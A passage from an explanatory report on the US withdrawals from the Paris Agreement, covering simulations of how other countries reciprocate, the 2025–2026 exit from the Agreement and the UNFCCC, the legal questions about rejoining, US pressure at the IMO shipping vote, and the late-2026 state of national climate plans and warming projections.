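In these cases, the other countries react only to the United States' pledges and emissions cuts, not to its legal membership, so a country that stayed in the agreement and did nothing would have the same effect as one that withdrew. The model therefore cannot answer Kemp's question of whether a hostile United States does more harm inside the agreement or outside it.

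Neither simulated withdrawal matches what happened, because the United States came back in 2021 with a much stronger target and then left again. In the model, a country's credibility halves whenever a review finds that it did nothing in either year, and recovers at the same pace however often the country has reversed course. Resources' *If the endangerment finding structurally hampers US climate policy* (2025) argues that a second withdrawal leaves a more persistent doubt about American promises. If so, the model lets credibility recover too quickly after a second withdrawal.

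### One round of pledging

Suppose a country would cut its emissions by 4 points whatever the others did. The United States produces 30 percent of all emissions outside that country and pledges a cut of 10 points. The remaining countries produce the other 70 percent and pledge 5 points. The average pledge, weighted by emissions, is 6.5 points, and multiplying it by a credibility of 0.8 gives 5.2. If the United States and the remaining countries also delivered cuts of the same size in the previous five years, and confidence in the stocktake is 0.8, the second average, which uses delivered cuts, is also 5.2.

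With a reciprocity of 0.5, the country adds half of 5.2 to its own 4 points and pledges 6.6. If the United States instead promises nothing and delivers nothing, the weighted average falls to 3.5, or 2.8 after the discount, and the country pledges 5.4.

| Reciprocity | Pledge with the US in | Pledge with the US out | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.0 | 4.0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 6.6 | 5.4 | 1.2 |
| 0.9 | 8.7 | 6.5 | 2.2 |

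The American weight in this example is about twice the country's real share of world emissions. With a weight of 0.14, the loss at a reciprocity of 0.5 would be about 0.6 points.

But the table includes only one country's first reaction. If all the other countries are small and behave in the same way, each then sees the rest pledge less and lowers its own pledge again. By the time pledges settle, the loss in the example has grown from 1.2 to 1.7 points at a reciprocity of 0.5, and from 2.2 to 4.4 points at 0.9. Strong reciprocity therefore makes the first reaction larger and the later rounds of cuts last longer.

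### What a million runs show

Nobody can directly observe how strongly governments reciprocate or how far they trust the reviews. The researchers therefore tried eleven values, from 0 to 1, for each of four numbers: reciprocity, compliance, confidence in the reviews and confidence in the stocktake. They also varied the extra cut that every country might volunteer in 2020, using six sizes from 0 to 5 points. They used a high and a low estimate of the emissions the first NDCs allowed, and ran the model with and without the progression principle, which they treated as a strict ban on weaker pledges. Combined with the three American cases, these choices give 1,054,152 settings.

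The next table gives the share of runs in which global emissions stayed within the larger of two estimates of the remaining budget for 2 °C. That budget equals 37 years of emissions at the current rate, counted from 2021.

| | No US withdrawal | Four-year delay | Ten-year delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Progression respected | 0.64% | 0.33% | 0.12% |
| Progression ignored | 0.47% | 0.23% | 0.08% |

These shares are not probabilities, because they give equal weight to every setting, including worlds in which no country ever keeps a promise. Among runs that respected progression, for instance, every success had an average compliance rate of at least 0.8. If the researchers had left out the lower rates as unrealistic, they would have dropped eight of the eleven values but lost no successes, and the share of successful runs would have risen from 0.64 percent to 2.3 percent. The comparison between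 columns is more informative because only American policy differs between them, but the exact ratios still depend on which settings the researchers chose to include.

At mid-range settings, world emissions keep rising and the American delay makes almost no difference, because the Paris process fails anyway. The delay matters most in the runs where the process works. With nearly all settings favourable and reciprocity at 0.9, world emissions could reach zero as early as 2080, but a ten-year American delay postpones this by about a decade. With no reciprocity, the delay adds only the emissions that the United States fails to cut.

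The effect on other countries is also delayed, because they need five to ten years to turn a new pledge into cuts, and the reviews and stocktakes add more time. In one of the favourable scenarios, the United States accounts for most of the extra emissions at first, but after about 2040 the other countries account for more. A treaty could therefore appear to be working for years after a departure had weakened it.

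There is little reason to trust the date itself, because in the same scenario American emissions fall below zero from around 2040, which would require the country to remove carbon from the air or pay for large cuts abroad. This happens partly because the program extends Obama's pledge far beyond its target year, and that pledge was ambitious relative to American emissions in 2015. The extension probably overstates both how much the United States would contribute and how much harm its absence would do.

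The other countries could make up for the delay, but only by doing more on their own initiative. When countries respected progression, some runs stayed within the budget without any extra cuts in 2020, as long as the United States took part. After a four-year delay, every successful run needed at least 1 extra point from each country, and after a ten-year delay at least 2. The lowest average reciprocity among the successful runs rose from 0.2 to 0.3 and then to 0.5. Most runs that met all of these minimums still exceeded the budget.

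In *Four more years of Donald Trump could ‘delay global emissions cuts’* (2020), Gabbatiss collected reactions from scholars outside the project. Urpelainen questioned the assumption that withdrawal would keep American emissions flat, because the agreement might merely "codify what would happen in any case". Sylvia Karlsson-Vinkhuyzen, who worked with Pickering on the comparison with Kyoto, objected that governments respond to domestic politics at least as much as to one another. Sælen agreed that the simulation's rules were simplified and called its runs "scenarios, not predictions".

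### The price of responsiveness

The Paris Agreement relies on governments responding to one another's pledges. If they didn't, the five-year cycle would only record what each had already decided to do. Because governments reciprocate, one country's effort can raise another's, but its retreat can also lower it. Trust in the reviews strengthens both effects, because a country whose promises others believe can raise their pledges more, and lower them more if it withdraws.

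This is not a reason to design out reciprocity, because in the worked example a highly responsive country still pledges 6.5 points without the United States, while an unresponsive one pledges 4. The responsive country loses more only because its pledge was higher to begin with. However, the formula guarantees this result, because as long as the others are cutting emissions on the whole, their efforts can only add to a country's own willingness. The model does not allow for a government that feels cheated and does less than it would have done alone.

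The simulation also leaves out deterrence. In Barrett's model, each member stays because the others would stop cutting emissions if it left. The simulation assumes the American retreat, so other countries' reactions cannot prevent it and can only make matters worse.

Reciprocity may deter poorly in any case, because a country that responds to a defector by making smaller emissions cuts also harms every other country. *Collective Reciprocity and the Failure of Climate Change Mitigation Treaties* calls this "collective reciprocity" and distinguishes it from "club reciprocity", in which members withhold a benefit from the defector alone. The paper argues that collective reciprocity can sustain only limited treaties.

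The same four researchers had already modelled such clubs, with market access as the benefit. In a further version, Sprinz and colleagues also let members promise deeper cuts in return for new members. These conditional promises helped clubs grow, but they increased the average loss caused by an American refusal to join, from 5 to 12 percentage points of world emissions. At one high level of market benefits, between four and nine other large emitters, such as Brazil and Canada, dropped out too. In a few runs, however, India joined because China and the European Union offered it the deal they would otherwise have offered the United States.

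Cash payments avoided much of this problem. With payments totalling $66 billion, the European Union alone could assemble a club covering 63 percent of world emissions. Whether the United States was willing to be a follower made no difference, because paying it to join would have cost too much. If the United States had helped fund the payments, the two could have assembled a club covering 87 percent. But governments find it harder to win domestic support for such payments than for trade benefits or conditional promises.

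### Do governments match one another?

The simulation assumes that reciprocity is zero or positive. Many economic models of climate cooperation instead assume that a country does less when others do more. With a reciprocity of −0.2, the country in the example would pledge 3.0 points if the United States stayed and 3.4 if it left, so a withdrawal would prompt others to do slightly more. Sælen and colleagues left out negative values because the Paris goals would then clearly be out of reach. They based the positive values on experiments in which individuals match one another's contributions, which is weak evidence for a claim about governments.

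Houser, Larsen and Greenstone (2023), in *Does the World Free Ride on US Pledges*, tried to measure reciprocity between states by comparing each country's pledge with a forecast of its emissions made just before the pledge, then dividing the rest of the world's promised cuts by America's. For 2030, the first NDCs gave a ratio of 3.9, meaning that other countries promised 3.9 tonnes of cuts for every American tonne. The updated NDCs gave 2.5 to 3.0, and long-term net-zero targets gave 7.0 to 10.8 for 2050.

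This "Climate Reciprocity Ratio" does not show that any country made its pledge in response to another's. The United States produced about 14 percent of world emissions, so if every country had independently pledged to cut its emissions by the same percentage, the ratio would still have been about 6. Houser and colleagues suggest that American pledges prompted some of the others, and the 2014 joint announcement with China makes that plausible, but the ratio would be the same if they had prompted none.

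A better test is whether countries raised their targets more when their partners had set strong ones. *From Gridlock to Ratchet* (Rowan, 2025) found that they did. Of the 112 countries whose targets Rowan could compare, 73 promised more in 2021 than in 2015, nine promised the same and 30 promised less. Countries tended to set stronger targets in 2021 if states that belonged to many of the same international organisations had set strong ones in 2015. Countries whose trading partners had strong targets also tended to set stronger ones, although free riding would predict the opposite. That link faded once Rowan took political ties into account.

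Van Coppenolle (2025), in *The Power of Peers*, used a similar method and found no link between the targets of countries that belong to the same organisations. Targets converged among countries in the same region, with similar levels of democracy or with similar votes at the UN General Assembly, but diverged among countries with similar incomes. Rowan measured ambition by percentage cuts from 2010 levels, while Van Coppenolle used Robiou du Pont and Meinshausen's method, which judges each target against the fairness rule that suits the country best.

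Both studies are evidence against the view that governments set climate targets in isolation, and neither supports simple free riding. But similar countries may also move together for other reasons. Neighbouring democracies, for example, may have faced the same fall in solar prices and the same protests. Neither study isolates the response to the United States. If political closeness matters more than size, a US retreat would affect the United States' closest partners most, whereas the simulation weights countries only by their emissions.

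The pledges of 2020 and 2021 cannot test the simulation directly. Reciprocity has no effect in that round of the simulation because credibility is still zero, so the strong European target and the lack of further exits are compatible with any value of reciprocity. If Rowan is right, governments responded to one another's promises sooner than they do in the model. Under its own assumptions, the model can first be tested against the pledges due in 2025, after the first review of what countries had delivered.

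### Do voters?

Voters could give governments a reason to reciprocate. *Improving public support for climate action through multilateralism* (Bechtel, Scheve and van Lieshout 2022) reports a 2019 survey that asked 6,000 people in France, Germany and the United Kingdom about a national carbon tax. Support was 53 percent if their country acted alone and 59 percent if other major economies also adopted the tax.

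A second experiment, which included Americans, varied the costs at home and abroad. Very high costs at home reduced support for a policy by 25 points when other countries bore very low costs, and by 21 points when they bore very high ones. Higher costs abroad therefore offset only about a sixth of the lost support. Support gained most when costs at home and abroad were equal.

*They reduce, we reduce* (Tam, Ohnuma and colleagues, 2025) found a similar pattern among 4,000 people in China, India, Japan and the United States. Those who thought other countries were making an effort were more likely to support climate policies at home. This was a correlation, and supporting climate policy may instead make people more hopeful about other countries' efforts.

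The simulation assumes that people punish a retreat as readily as they reward an effort, because it uses the same number for both responses. *Domestic provision of global public goods* (Beiser-McGrath and Bernauer, 2022) reports survey experiments in China and the United States in which news of falling emissions abroad raised support for further cuts at home. News of rising emissions did not always lead people to favour a response in kind. Their reaction depended on which country's emissions were rising and on their own country's record. An earlier study of the same two countries, Beiser-McGrath and Bernauer's *Commitment-Failures Are Unlikely to Undermine Public Support for the Paris Agreement*, reached the conclusion in its title. If governments share this asymmetry, the simulation exaggerates how far a retreat spreads.

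The most direct evidence is a survey in Argentina, which the political scientists Sabrina Arias and Lotem Bassan-Nygate describe in Good Authority's *When Trump withdraws from global agreements, will the public follow?* (2026). Among respondents who read about the second American withdrawal, concern about climate change fell slightly, but support for the Paris Agreement barely moved. Support did fall among those who read that Argentina itself might leave. A government that depends on American aid or trade may still react to an American withdrawal, even if its voters do not.

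## The second US withdrawal, 2025–2026

The second American withdrawal went further than the first. The United States left the Paris Agreement on 27 January 2026 and has given notice that it will leave the UNFCCC, the parent treaty, in February 2027. No other country has left either treaty. But the United States also pressured other governments, and in October 2025 it helped stop them from adopting binding climate rules for shipping, which they had still not adopted as of December 2026.

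### Two notices

On 20 January 2025, the first day of his second term, President Trump ordered the US to withdraw from the Paris Agreement. *Putting America First in International Environmental Agreements* (Executive Order 14162, Federal Register, 2025) also revoked the country's international climate finance plan and directed officials to cancel any financial commitment made under the UNFCCC.

Trump declared that the United States would treat the withdrawal as effective as soon as it gave notice, but the UN's formal notification, *United States of America* (2025), set the exit for a year after that notice. During that year the United States was legally a party but behaved as if it had already left. According to Carbon Brief's *What Trump's US exit from UNFCCC and IPCC could mean*, the United States failed to report its emissions, in breach of the UNFCCC.

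On 7 January 2026 Trump signed a memorandum directing officials to withdraw the United States from 66 international bodies, including the UNFCCC and the UN's climate science panel, the IPCC. For UN bodies, the Federal Register's *Withdrawing the United States From International Organizations, Conventions, and Treaties* (2026) defines withdrawal as ending participation or funding "to the extent permitted by law". This left some doubt about whether the United States would formally quit the UNFCCC, but it did so seven weeks later. The United Nations' *United States of America* (2026) gives the date the exit takes effect.

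| | Paris Agreement | UNFCCC |
|---|---|---|
| Presidential instruction | 20 January 2025 | 7 January 2026 |
| Notice to the UN | 27 January 2025 | 27 February 2026 |
| Exit | 27 January 2026 | 27 February 2027 |

### Why the parent treaty matters

The United States is the first country to announce that it will leave the UNFCCC. During its first absence from the Paris Agreement, it stayed in this parent treaty, so it kept its vote at the COP and could rejoin the Agreement within 30 days. From February 2027 it will have neither advantage. It will be able to attend the COP as an observer but not block a consensus, and it will have no treaty duty to report its emissions.

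Only UNFCCC parties can join the Paris Agreement, so a future president would have to rejoin the UNFCCC first, which takes 90 days. If the president filed the papers on inauguration day, 20 January 2029, the United States would become a UNFCCC party again on 20 April. If it had to wait until then to accept the Paris Agreement, it would rejoin that agreement around 20 May, after an absence of more than three years, compared with 107 days the first time.

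Some of Trump's allies wanted to leave the UNFCCC, hoping that a later president would need a two-thirds majority in the Senate to rejoin. Bravender and Schonhardt (2024) reported the plan in *How Trump Could Exit The Paris Climate Deal*, ten months before Trump returned to office. The Competitive Enterprise Institute, an American think tank that opposes climate regulation, argued in *Trump withdraws from UN Framework Convention; ends illusion we’ll always have Paris* that leaving the UNFCCC had blocked any return to the Paris Agreement by executive action.

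Experts on the negotiations disagree about how the exit will affect the talks. Jake Schmidt of the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, told Carbon Brief that they would probably go better without Trump's officials. Sue Biniaz, an American lawyer who helped design the Paris Agreement, pointed out that the United States had often brokered compromises and that the remaining parties might find it harder to agree. Both may be right, since Schmidt was comparing the American absence with the presence of a hostile delegation, while Biniaz was comparing it with the presence of a constructive one.

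### Could a president rejoin without the Senate?

The Senate approved the UNFCCC in 1992. The US Constitution requires a two-thirds Senate vote to make a treaty but has no provision for leaving one. Lawfare's *Can a President Unilaterally Withdraw—and Rejoin—the UN Climate Treaty?* (2026) discusses whether a president can unilaterally leave a Senate-approved treaty and whether a later president can rejoin it the same way.

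*Withdrawing from the UN Climate Negotiations* (2026) recounts that Harold Koh, a former legal adviser to the State Department, argued in 2018 that no president can withdraw unilaterally from any international agreement. Biniaz says the mainstream view is that a president can, and presidents have done so. The Supreme Court could have settled the matter in 1979, when Senator Barry Goldwater challenged President Carter's decision to end a defence treaty with Taiwan, but it dismissed the case without deciding who was right. Congress could try to forbid withdrawal by law, as it did for NATO, but it has not done so for the UNFCCC.

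Whether a president could rejoin the UN climate convention without a new Senate vote depends on whether the Senate's 1992 consent still applies. That vote may have authorised the US to join only once, which it did under the first President Bush. Jean Galbraith, a law professor at the University of Pennsylvania, argues in Verfassungsblog's *Retreating from Internationalism* (2026) that the Senate's resolution is still on the books, so a president could use it again. She calls this route "untested but feasible".

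Oona Hathaway of Yale Law School also sees a very strong case for rejoining without a new Senate vote. Her precedents are the International Labour Organization, which the United States left under President Ford and rejoined under President Carter, and UNESCO, the UN's cultural agency, which it has left and rejoined twice. The parallel is imperfect because Congress had authorised both memberships by ordinary legislation, not by a Senate treaty vote. Joanna Depledge, a Cambridge specialist in climate negotiations, thinks the Senate would have to vote again and that there is therefore "no way back now" into the climate treaties.

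Galbraith's argument has a practical advantage because a president would only have to notify the UN, and anyone who objected would have to persuade a court to intervene. Michael Gerrard, a climate lawyer at Columbia University, told E&E News (*Trump erased the Senate's 1992 vote on a climate treaty*) that judges might refuse to hear such a case because they considered it a political question or because nobody had the right to sue. A willing president could therefore probably rejoin, but a hostile successor could exploit the unresolved legal question.

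A new Senate vote would be a much higher barrier. Approval would take 67 votes if all 100 senators voted, and neither party has held that many seats since the 1960s. In January 2026 Senator John Barrasso and 23 other Republicans introduced a bill that would require such a vote before the United States joined or rejoined any climate agreement. The Washington Times (2026) gave the bill poor odds, which worsened when Democrats won control of Congress that November.

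### Duties outside the treaties

Leaving both treaties does not end a country's legal duties on climate change. In its July 2025 advisory opinion, the International Court of Justice said that countries inside and outside the treaties also have duties under customary international law, the unwritten rules that states follow because they regard them as binding. These rules require states to take serious care to prevent significant harm to the climate and to cooperate with each other in doing so.

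The Court said that a state outside the treaties may count as meeting these duties if it cooperates with the treaty members in an equivalent way. Otherwise, it bears the full burden of proving that its policies meet the customary standard. A country that left the Paris Agreement but kept cutting emissions and publishing its data would have a reasonable defence, much stronger than that of a country that also dismantled its climate policies. A state that breaches these duties may have to stop the harmful conduct and compensate others who can prove that the conduct caused their losses.

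Leaving therefore frees the United States mainly from specific duties, such as filing an NDC every five years and submitting to expert review. The remaining duties are vaguer and harder to enforce. Advisory opinions do not bind states, and the Court can hear a case against a country only with its consent. The United States ended its general consent in 1986. The opinion may matter more in other countries' national courts, as it did in one in The Hague, than in restraining the United States.

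### An empty chair and unpaid bills

The United States sent no delegation to COP30 in Brazil in 2025 or to COP31 in Turkey in 2026, though it had continued to send negotiators throughout the first withdrawal. Paul Watkinson, a former French negotiator, told Carbon Brief that the formal exit would change little, because the United States had already stopped attending, paying and reporting.

The United States normally provides about 22 percent of the UNFCCC secretariat's core budget. Michael Bloomberg and other philanthropists promised to cover the gap left by the United States, as Bloomberg had during Trump's first term. The administration also cancelled $4 billion in pledges to the Green Climate Fund and gave up its seat on the fund's board. The United States has provided about 30 percent of all voluntary contributions to the IPCC, but gave nothing in 2025. Scientists at American institutions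 still work on IPCC reports, and universities and charities raise money for their travel.

Donors can replace money more easily than official data. Robbie Andrew of the Norwegian climate institute CICERO says that outsiders can estimate American carbon dioxide emissions from energy quite closely, as long as the government keeps publishing its energy statistics. Emissions from farming and land use are far harder to estimate. The Paris reviews depend on countries seeing what the others are doing, so a gap in the second-largest emitter's data weakens the reviews even if every other country reports in full.

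### The shipping vote

The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN agency that regulates shipping, provides the clearest evidence of what a hostile power can do outside the Paris Agreement. Ships produce about 3 percent of global greenhouse gas emissions. In April 2025 IMO members approved the Net-Zero Framework, which would require ships to meet two tiers of targets for lowering the emissions intensity of their fuel between 2028 and 2035. A ship that missed them would have to buy "remedial units", at a cost that depended on its shortfall, and the proceeds would go into a fund to help developing countries clean up their shipping.

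The April vote needed only a simple majority. *US Becomes Eco-Enemy #1 in Rejecting IMO Net-Zero Framework* reports that it passed 63 to 16. Formal adoption, due that October, required a two-thirds majority among the 108 states that had ratified the relevant treaty.

The American campaign began publicly in August, when four cabinet members issued the US Department of Energy's *Joint Statement on Protecting American Consumers and Shipping Industries* (2025). The statement rejected the framework as a global carbon tax and warned of retaliation against countries that supported it. A week before the October meeting, officials threatened those countries with visa restrictions, port fees and sanctions.

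In *Trump officials accused of bullying tactics to kill a climate measure*, Friedman, Bearak and Smialek report nine diplomats' accounts of threats made in private during the campaign. The diplomats said American officials warned that sailors from the Philippines could lose the right to land at US ports, and told a Jamaican negotiator he would never visit the United States again. Mathiesen, Gavin and colleagues (2025) report in *US accused of threatening EU diplomats in bid to kill shipping rules* that European negotiators heard threats that family members could lose their visas.

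The administration denied making personal threats but acknowledged that it had derailed the deal. Energy Secretary Chris Wright said he had spoken to officials in about 20 countries. The diplomats spoke anonymously, so outsiders cannot check the details, but the threats against countries are on the public record.

On 17 October Saudi Arabia proposed adjourning the meeting for a year. Argus' *IMO meeting fails to adopt GHG pricing* (2025) reported 57 votes in favour, 49 against and 21 abstentions. Postponement needed only a simple majority, so it would have failed if four of the 57 had voted against it. The 49 countries that wanted to continue were 46 percent of those voting for or against, well short of the two-thirds needed for adoption, although some of those that voted for delay might still have backed the framework in a final vote.

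Friedman and colleagues write that more than 100 countries had been ready to approve the deal, but only 63 had voted for it in April, which suggests weaker support. Threats also don't explain every change of position. CIMAC's *Extraordinary IMO MEPC meeting fails to adopt Net Zero Framework* notes that China and India voted for the delay, while Japan, South Korea, Greece and Cyprus abstained. China had supported the framework in April, and fear of losing visas explains its change less well than it would explain a Caribbean country's vote. Saudi Arabia and other oil producers had their own reasons to oppose the plan. The vote was close, so American pressure probably decided whether the motion passed, but the framework might have failed even without that pressure.

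In this campaign, the United States threatened countries that wanted to take part, the reverse of the Montreal Protocol's method of threatening those that stayed out. The simulation by Sælen and colleagues does not include this kind of pressure.

The United States, however, was acting partly from inside. It was a voting member of the IMO, which is not among the 66 bodies Trump later decided to leave, and on the day of the vote it was still legally a party to the Paris Agreement.

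The delay has lasted more than a year. Schuler (2026) reported in *IMO Net-Zero Framework Holds Ground After Latest Round of Climate Talks* that the framework was still largely intact in September 2026 despite another American push to weaken it. The IMO had set aside 4 December for the postponed vote, but used the day to continue its regular meeting. Gao (2026) reported in *Global shipping emissions talks face hurdles as industry seeks regulatory certainty* that Arsenio Dominguez, the head of the IMO, said forcing a decision at the expense of unity could make the rules harder to put into practice.

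Governments instead approved an outline for a new legal text. The outline starts with one set of targets, which would split into two at an unspecified date, and doesn't specify how strict they would be. Carbon Brief's *Deadlocked UN shipping talks yield compromise text that weakens climate regulations* (2026) adds that companies could meet their obligations by investing in cleaner shipping and might earn a return, so a company could profit from missing its targets. The rules would take effect in 2029, two years later than planned, and ships would have to comply from 2030. Talks resume in April 2027 on the new text rather than the framework approved in 2025.

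Most countries, including China, still supported the framework's basic design, but a determined minority had obtained a delay and a weaker starting point. A binding rule adopted by vote is an easy target for this kind of pressure, because opponents know the date of the vote and how many countries they need to win over. NDCs are not put to a vote like this, so the United States would have to threaten governments over their climate plans one by one, and success with one government would leave the other plans in place.

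### Who followed

The Paris Agreement had 194 parties after the US withdrew, compared with 198 in the UNFCCC. The Harvard Environmental & Energy Law Program lists the other three countries outside the agreement as Iran, Libya and Yemen. These three signed it but never ratified it, so the United States remains the only country to have joined and left.

Membership figures lag behind decisions to leave, because leaving takes a year. A government that gave notice on the day of the American exit would still be a party until 27 January 2027. Statements and boycotts can show much earlier that a government intends to leave.

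Argentina came closest to leaving the Paris Agreement as well. In November 2024, the week after Trump's election, President Javier Milei called the country's negotiators home from COP29, and his government said it was reconsidering its climate policy. In February 2025 Milei announced that Argentina would follow the United States out of the World Health Organization, but he kept it in the Paris Agreement. His government was plainly willing to copy an American exit, but staying in the agreement required it to do very little.

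The Indonesian president's climate envoy, Hashim Djojohadikusumo, asked in January 2025 why his country should comply if the United States did not. Urpelainen and Van de Graaf had hoped that this kind of reciprocity would prove weak, and Indonesia also stayed in the agreement. *The U.S. Quit Global Climate Talks* (Gelles and Friedman, 2026) reports that 197 countries had representatives at COP31 in November 2026. It says that several governments had weakened their climate policies, but names none that was preparing to leave the treaty.

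### Do others expect a return?

Democrats won the US midterm elections in the week before the leaders' speeches at COP31. About 19 Democratic members of the House of Representatives then travelled to the conference; EconoTimes' *U.S. Democrats Press for Paris Agreement Return at COP31* (2026) reports 18. One of them, Yassamin Ansari, said the election result was a chance to begin preparing a return to the Paris Agreement, although Congress cannot rejoin the treaty by itself. She acknowledged that the United States had damaged its partners' trust, and expected it to resume a leading role only under a Democratic president in 2029.

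The delegation is good evidence that many Democrats want to return, but weak evidence that other governments expect the United States to do so. Most of the optimism Gelles and Friedman recorded came from Americans, including John Kerry, Biden's former climate envoy. Tina Stege, the lead negotiator for the Marshall Islands, welcomed "positive messages" from the United States, but Nepal's finance minister, Swarnim Waglé, said that other countries retreat when America appears to withdraw. The election also came too late to influence the climate plans governments had filed in 2025.

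Even governments that expect a Democratic victory in 2028 have reason to doubt that it would secure lasting American participation. The United States has now joined the agreement twice and left twice, and a president who rejoined in 2029 could not stop a successor from leaving again. In the earlier example, a country that saw an 80 percent chance of American participation throughout the decade pledged a 48 percent cut. If a second exit lowers that estimate to 30 percent, the pledge falls to 43 percent, even if the country still thinks the United States will return at some point. Galbraith argues that a new administration would need to show credibly that the United States had become a more reliable partner, and that this effort would probably have to begin in Congress.

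## Whether other countries held course by late 2026

By mid-November 2026, 167 of the Paris Agreement's 194 parties had filed new climate plans, most of them after the deadline. Together, the plans don't speed up emission cuts, and the UN expects about 2.6 °C of warming even if every country carries them out. Removing the American targets raises such estimates by about a tenth of a degree at most. Progress had already stalled while the United States was still a member. The COP31 conference in Antalya, Turkey, ended without its main decision after a dispute over fossil fuels that began long before the American exit.

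### Late plans from most countries

The plans for 2035 were due in February 2025, nine months before COP30 opened in Belém, Brazil. UNFCCC's *2025 NDC Synthesis Report* (2025) counted only 64 parties with new plans by the end of September. Another 49 had filed by 9 November, the day before the conference began, according to a UNFCCC update. The European Union and its 27 members, which share a single plan, made up 28 of those 49.

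Countries kept submitting plans throughout 2026. The secretariat's next report covered 154 countries, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *World's climate pledges would cut emissions a tenth of what's needed*. The latest count comes from UNFCCC's *Presidency-led Party-driven cover decision* (2026), a draft of the text that failed in Antalya.

| Date | Parties with a new plan | Share of world emissions |
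|---|---|---|
| 30 September 2025 | 64 | About 30% |
| 9 November 2025 | 113 | 69% |
| End of August 2026 | 154 | 71% |
| 18 November 2026 | 167 | – |

Between November 2025 and August 2026, the number of parties whose plans the secretariat counted rose by 41, but the share of emissions those plans covered rose by only two percentage points. This is probably because the secretariat stopped counting the US plan that the Biden administration filed in December 2024.

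In November 2021, at about the same stage of the previous round, 151 countries had filed plans, including the United States. Participation has therefore held up without the United States. But in September 2025 the available plans covered less than a third of world emissions, so a government that wanted to see other countries' pledges before setting its own target had little information.

The reviews have also continued. By the time of COP31, 140 parties had submitted their first progress reports under the current rules, experts had completed 112 reviews, and 80 parties were taking part in the discussions that follow. The second reports are due on 31 December 2026.

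### Targets that go further without going faster

The progression principle requires each plan to go further than the last, but it sets no rate for cutting emissions. Arland, the invented country in the earlier example, planned to cut its emissions from 100 to 80 million tonnes over ten years, then to 75 million over the next five. Its second target is lower than its first, so it complies, even though its planned cuts slow from 2 million tonnes a year to 1 million.

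The International Energy Agency's *The new round of NDCs does not imply stronger annual emissions reductions* finds that the 2035 targets in countries' national pledges (NDCs) require no faster yearly cuts than the 2030 targets did. Hooijschuur, den Elzen and colleagues (2026) calculated in *The new NDCs for 2035* that meeting the new targets would bring world emissions in 2035 about 2.5 billion tonnes below the level expected for 2030. Emissions would have to fall much faster to keep warming below 2 °C, so the gap between expected emissions and the level needed would grow by about 5 billion tonnes from 2030 to 2035.

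The first global stocktake concluded in 2023 that existing plans fell short. But by March 2026, only about 15 parties, which together produce roughly 1 percent of world emissions, had used the new round to update their 2030 targets.

Hooijschuur and colleagues, most of whom work at PBL, the Dutch government's environmental assessment agency, also compared the large emitters' targets with the emissions they expect under current policies:

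- China promised to cut emissions 7–10 percent below their peak, without specifying how high the peak would be. India's target depends on how fast its economy grows. Both targets, and Russia's, allow more emissions than current policies are likely to produce.
- The European Union promised to cut emissions about 66–72 percent below the 1990 level. Its current policies would roughly achieve this, and the same is true of Japan's and South Africa's targets.
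- Brazil, which had weakened its pledge in 2020, promised much deeper cuts than its policies would deliver.

These comparisons depend on uncertain forecasts. When a country's policies match its target, either the target requires nothing new or the government has already passed the laws needed to meet it. The European and British targets are the only two in the G20 within the range of the cheapest global pathways for limiting warming to 1.5 °C.

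The Chinese, Indian and Russian targets are harder to defend as ambitious. If a target allows 100 units of emissions but current policies would lead to 90, analysts count 90, since a country is unlikely to pollute more because its plan permits it. Without this correction, projected emissions under the pledges would be 6.0–6.8 billion tonnes higher in 2035 and would exceed those under current policies. Much of the improvement that analysts attribute to the plans therefore comes from policies and technologies that are already cutting emissions.

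It is difficult to tell from the plans whether the American exit influenced these targets. Under the treaty, each country's pledge is supposed to reflect its highest possible ambition, so a government that had promised less because the United States left would have good reason not to say so. Indonesia's climate envoy publicly questioned why his country should comply, but such complaints aren't evidence of what Indonesia would otherwise have promised.

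Countries can reciprocate explicitly by making part of a target conditional on foreign aid or on ambitious action by others. Hooijschuur and colleagues estimate that meeting all the conditional targets would cut emissions in 2035 by a further 1.5 billion tonnes, about 3 percent of the world total. Countries may have reciprocated by more than this, since they can also respond to others when they set their unconditional targets.

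The evidence of a domestic cause is clearer in Europe. Climate Action Tracker's *EU slipping on action amid climate breakdown, aided by Germany* (2026) reports that the European Union's ambition slipped significantly in 2026 and that Germany's own retreat played an important part. European governments may also have worried about competing with American companies that face weaker climate rules, but they had disagreed about the cost of climate policy long before the US withdrawal.

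### How much warming the exit adds

Every year the UN Environment Programme (UNEP) compares countries' plans with the cuts needed to meet the Paris goals. Its October 2026 *Emissions Gap Report* projected 2.6 °C of warming by 2100 if countries carry out all their plans, and 2.8 °C if they only continue current policies. The projection for the plans had risen since the previous year, while the one for current policies had not changed.

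PBL's *UNEP Emissions Gap report 2025* (2025) gives the previous estimate as 2.3–2.5 °C, so the rise is 0.1 °C from the top of that range or 0.3 °C from the bottom. ABC News' *UN projections say world is losing ground* (2026), an Associated Press story, puts the rise at about 0.1 °C.

UNEP attributed the worse outlook to the formal US withdrawal and revised estimates of past emissions. Anne Olhoff, the report's lead author, told the Associated Press that the change in American policy would probably add 0.1 °C of warming by the end of the century. Climate Action Tracker, a research project that rates governments' climate policies, estimates in *Without rapid climate action, the world is heading to irrecoverable overshoot* (2026) that removing the American targets adds 0.06–0.07 °C. UNEP used data from Climate Action Tracker, so the similarity of the two estimates is weaker evidence than it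 would be if they were independent.

Climate Action Tracker estimates that the US exit explains about two-thirds of a 0.1 °C rise, but less than a quarter of a 0.3 °C rise. In either case, this is the direct effect of removing one country's promises from the total, because analysts now assume that the United States will follow its current policies instead of meeting its target. UNEP did not list weaker plans from other countries among its reasons.

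Revisions of this size are common. The 2024 edition projected 2.6–2.8 °C of warming if countries fully carried out their plans, and changes in method accounted for 0.1 °C of the apparent improvement in 2025. UNEP also warned in 2025 that the American exit would cancel about 0.1 °C of that improvement.

Climate Action Tracker's estimates for 2100 changed even less:

| If countries | Previous estimate | November 2026 |
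|---|---|---|
| Continue their current policies | 2.6 °C | 2.7 °C |
| Meet their 2030 and 2035 targets | 2.6 °C | 2.6 °C |
| Also meet their submitted or binding long-term targets | 2.2 °C | 2.1 °C |
| Keep every promise, including announced net-zero goals | 1.9 °C | 1.9 °C |

The first estimate rose mostly because of new data and refined projections, not major policy changes. Climate Action Tracker had already removed the American target in 2025, so the second estimate did not rise in 2026.

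Climate Action Tracker concludes that collective progress has essentially stalled for five years, with retreats in some countries cancelling out advances in others. It says the United States, Canada and New Zealand are rolling back their policies. Its previous update, *Little change in warming outlook for four years*, dated the slowdown to around 2020, after five years of clear improvement.

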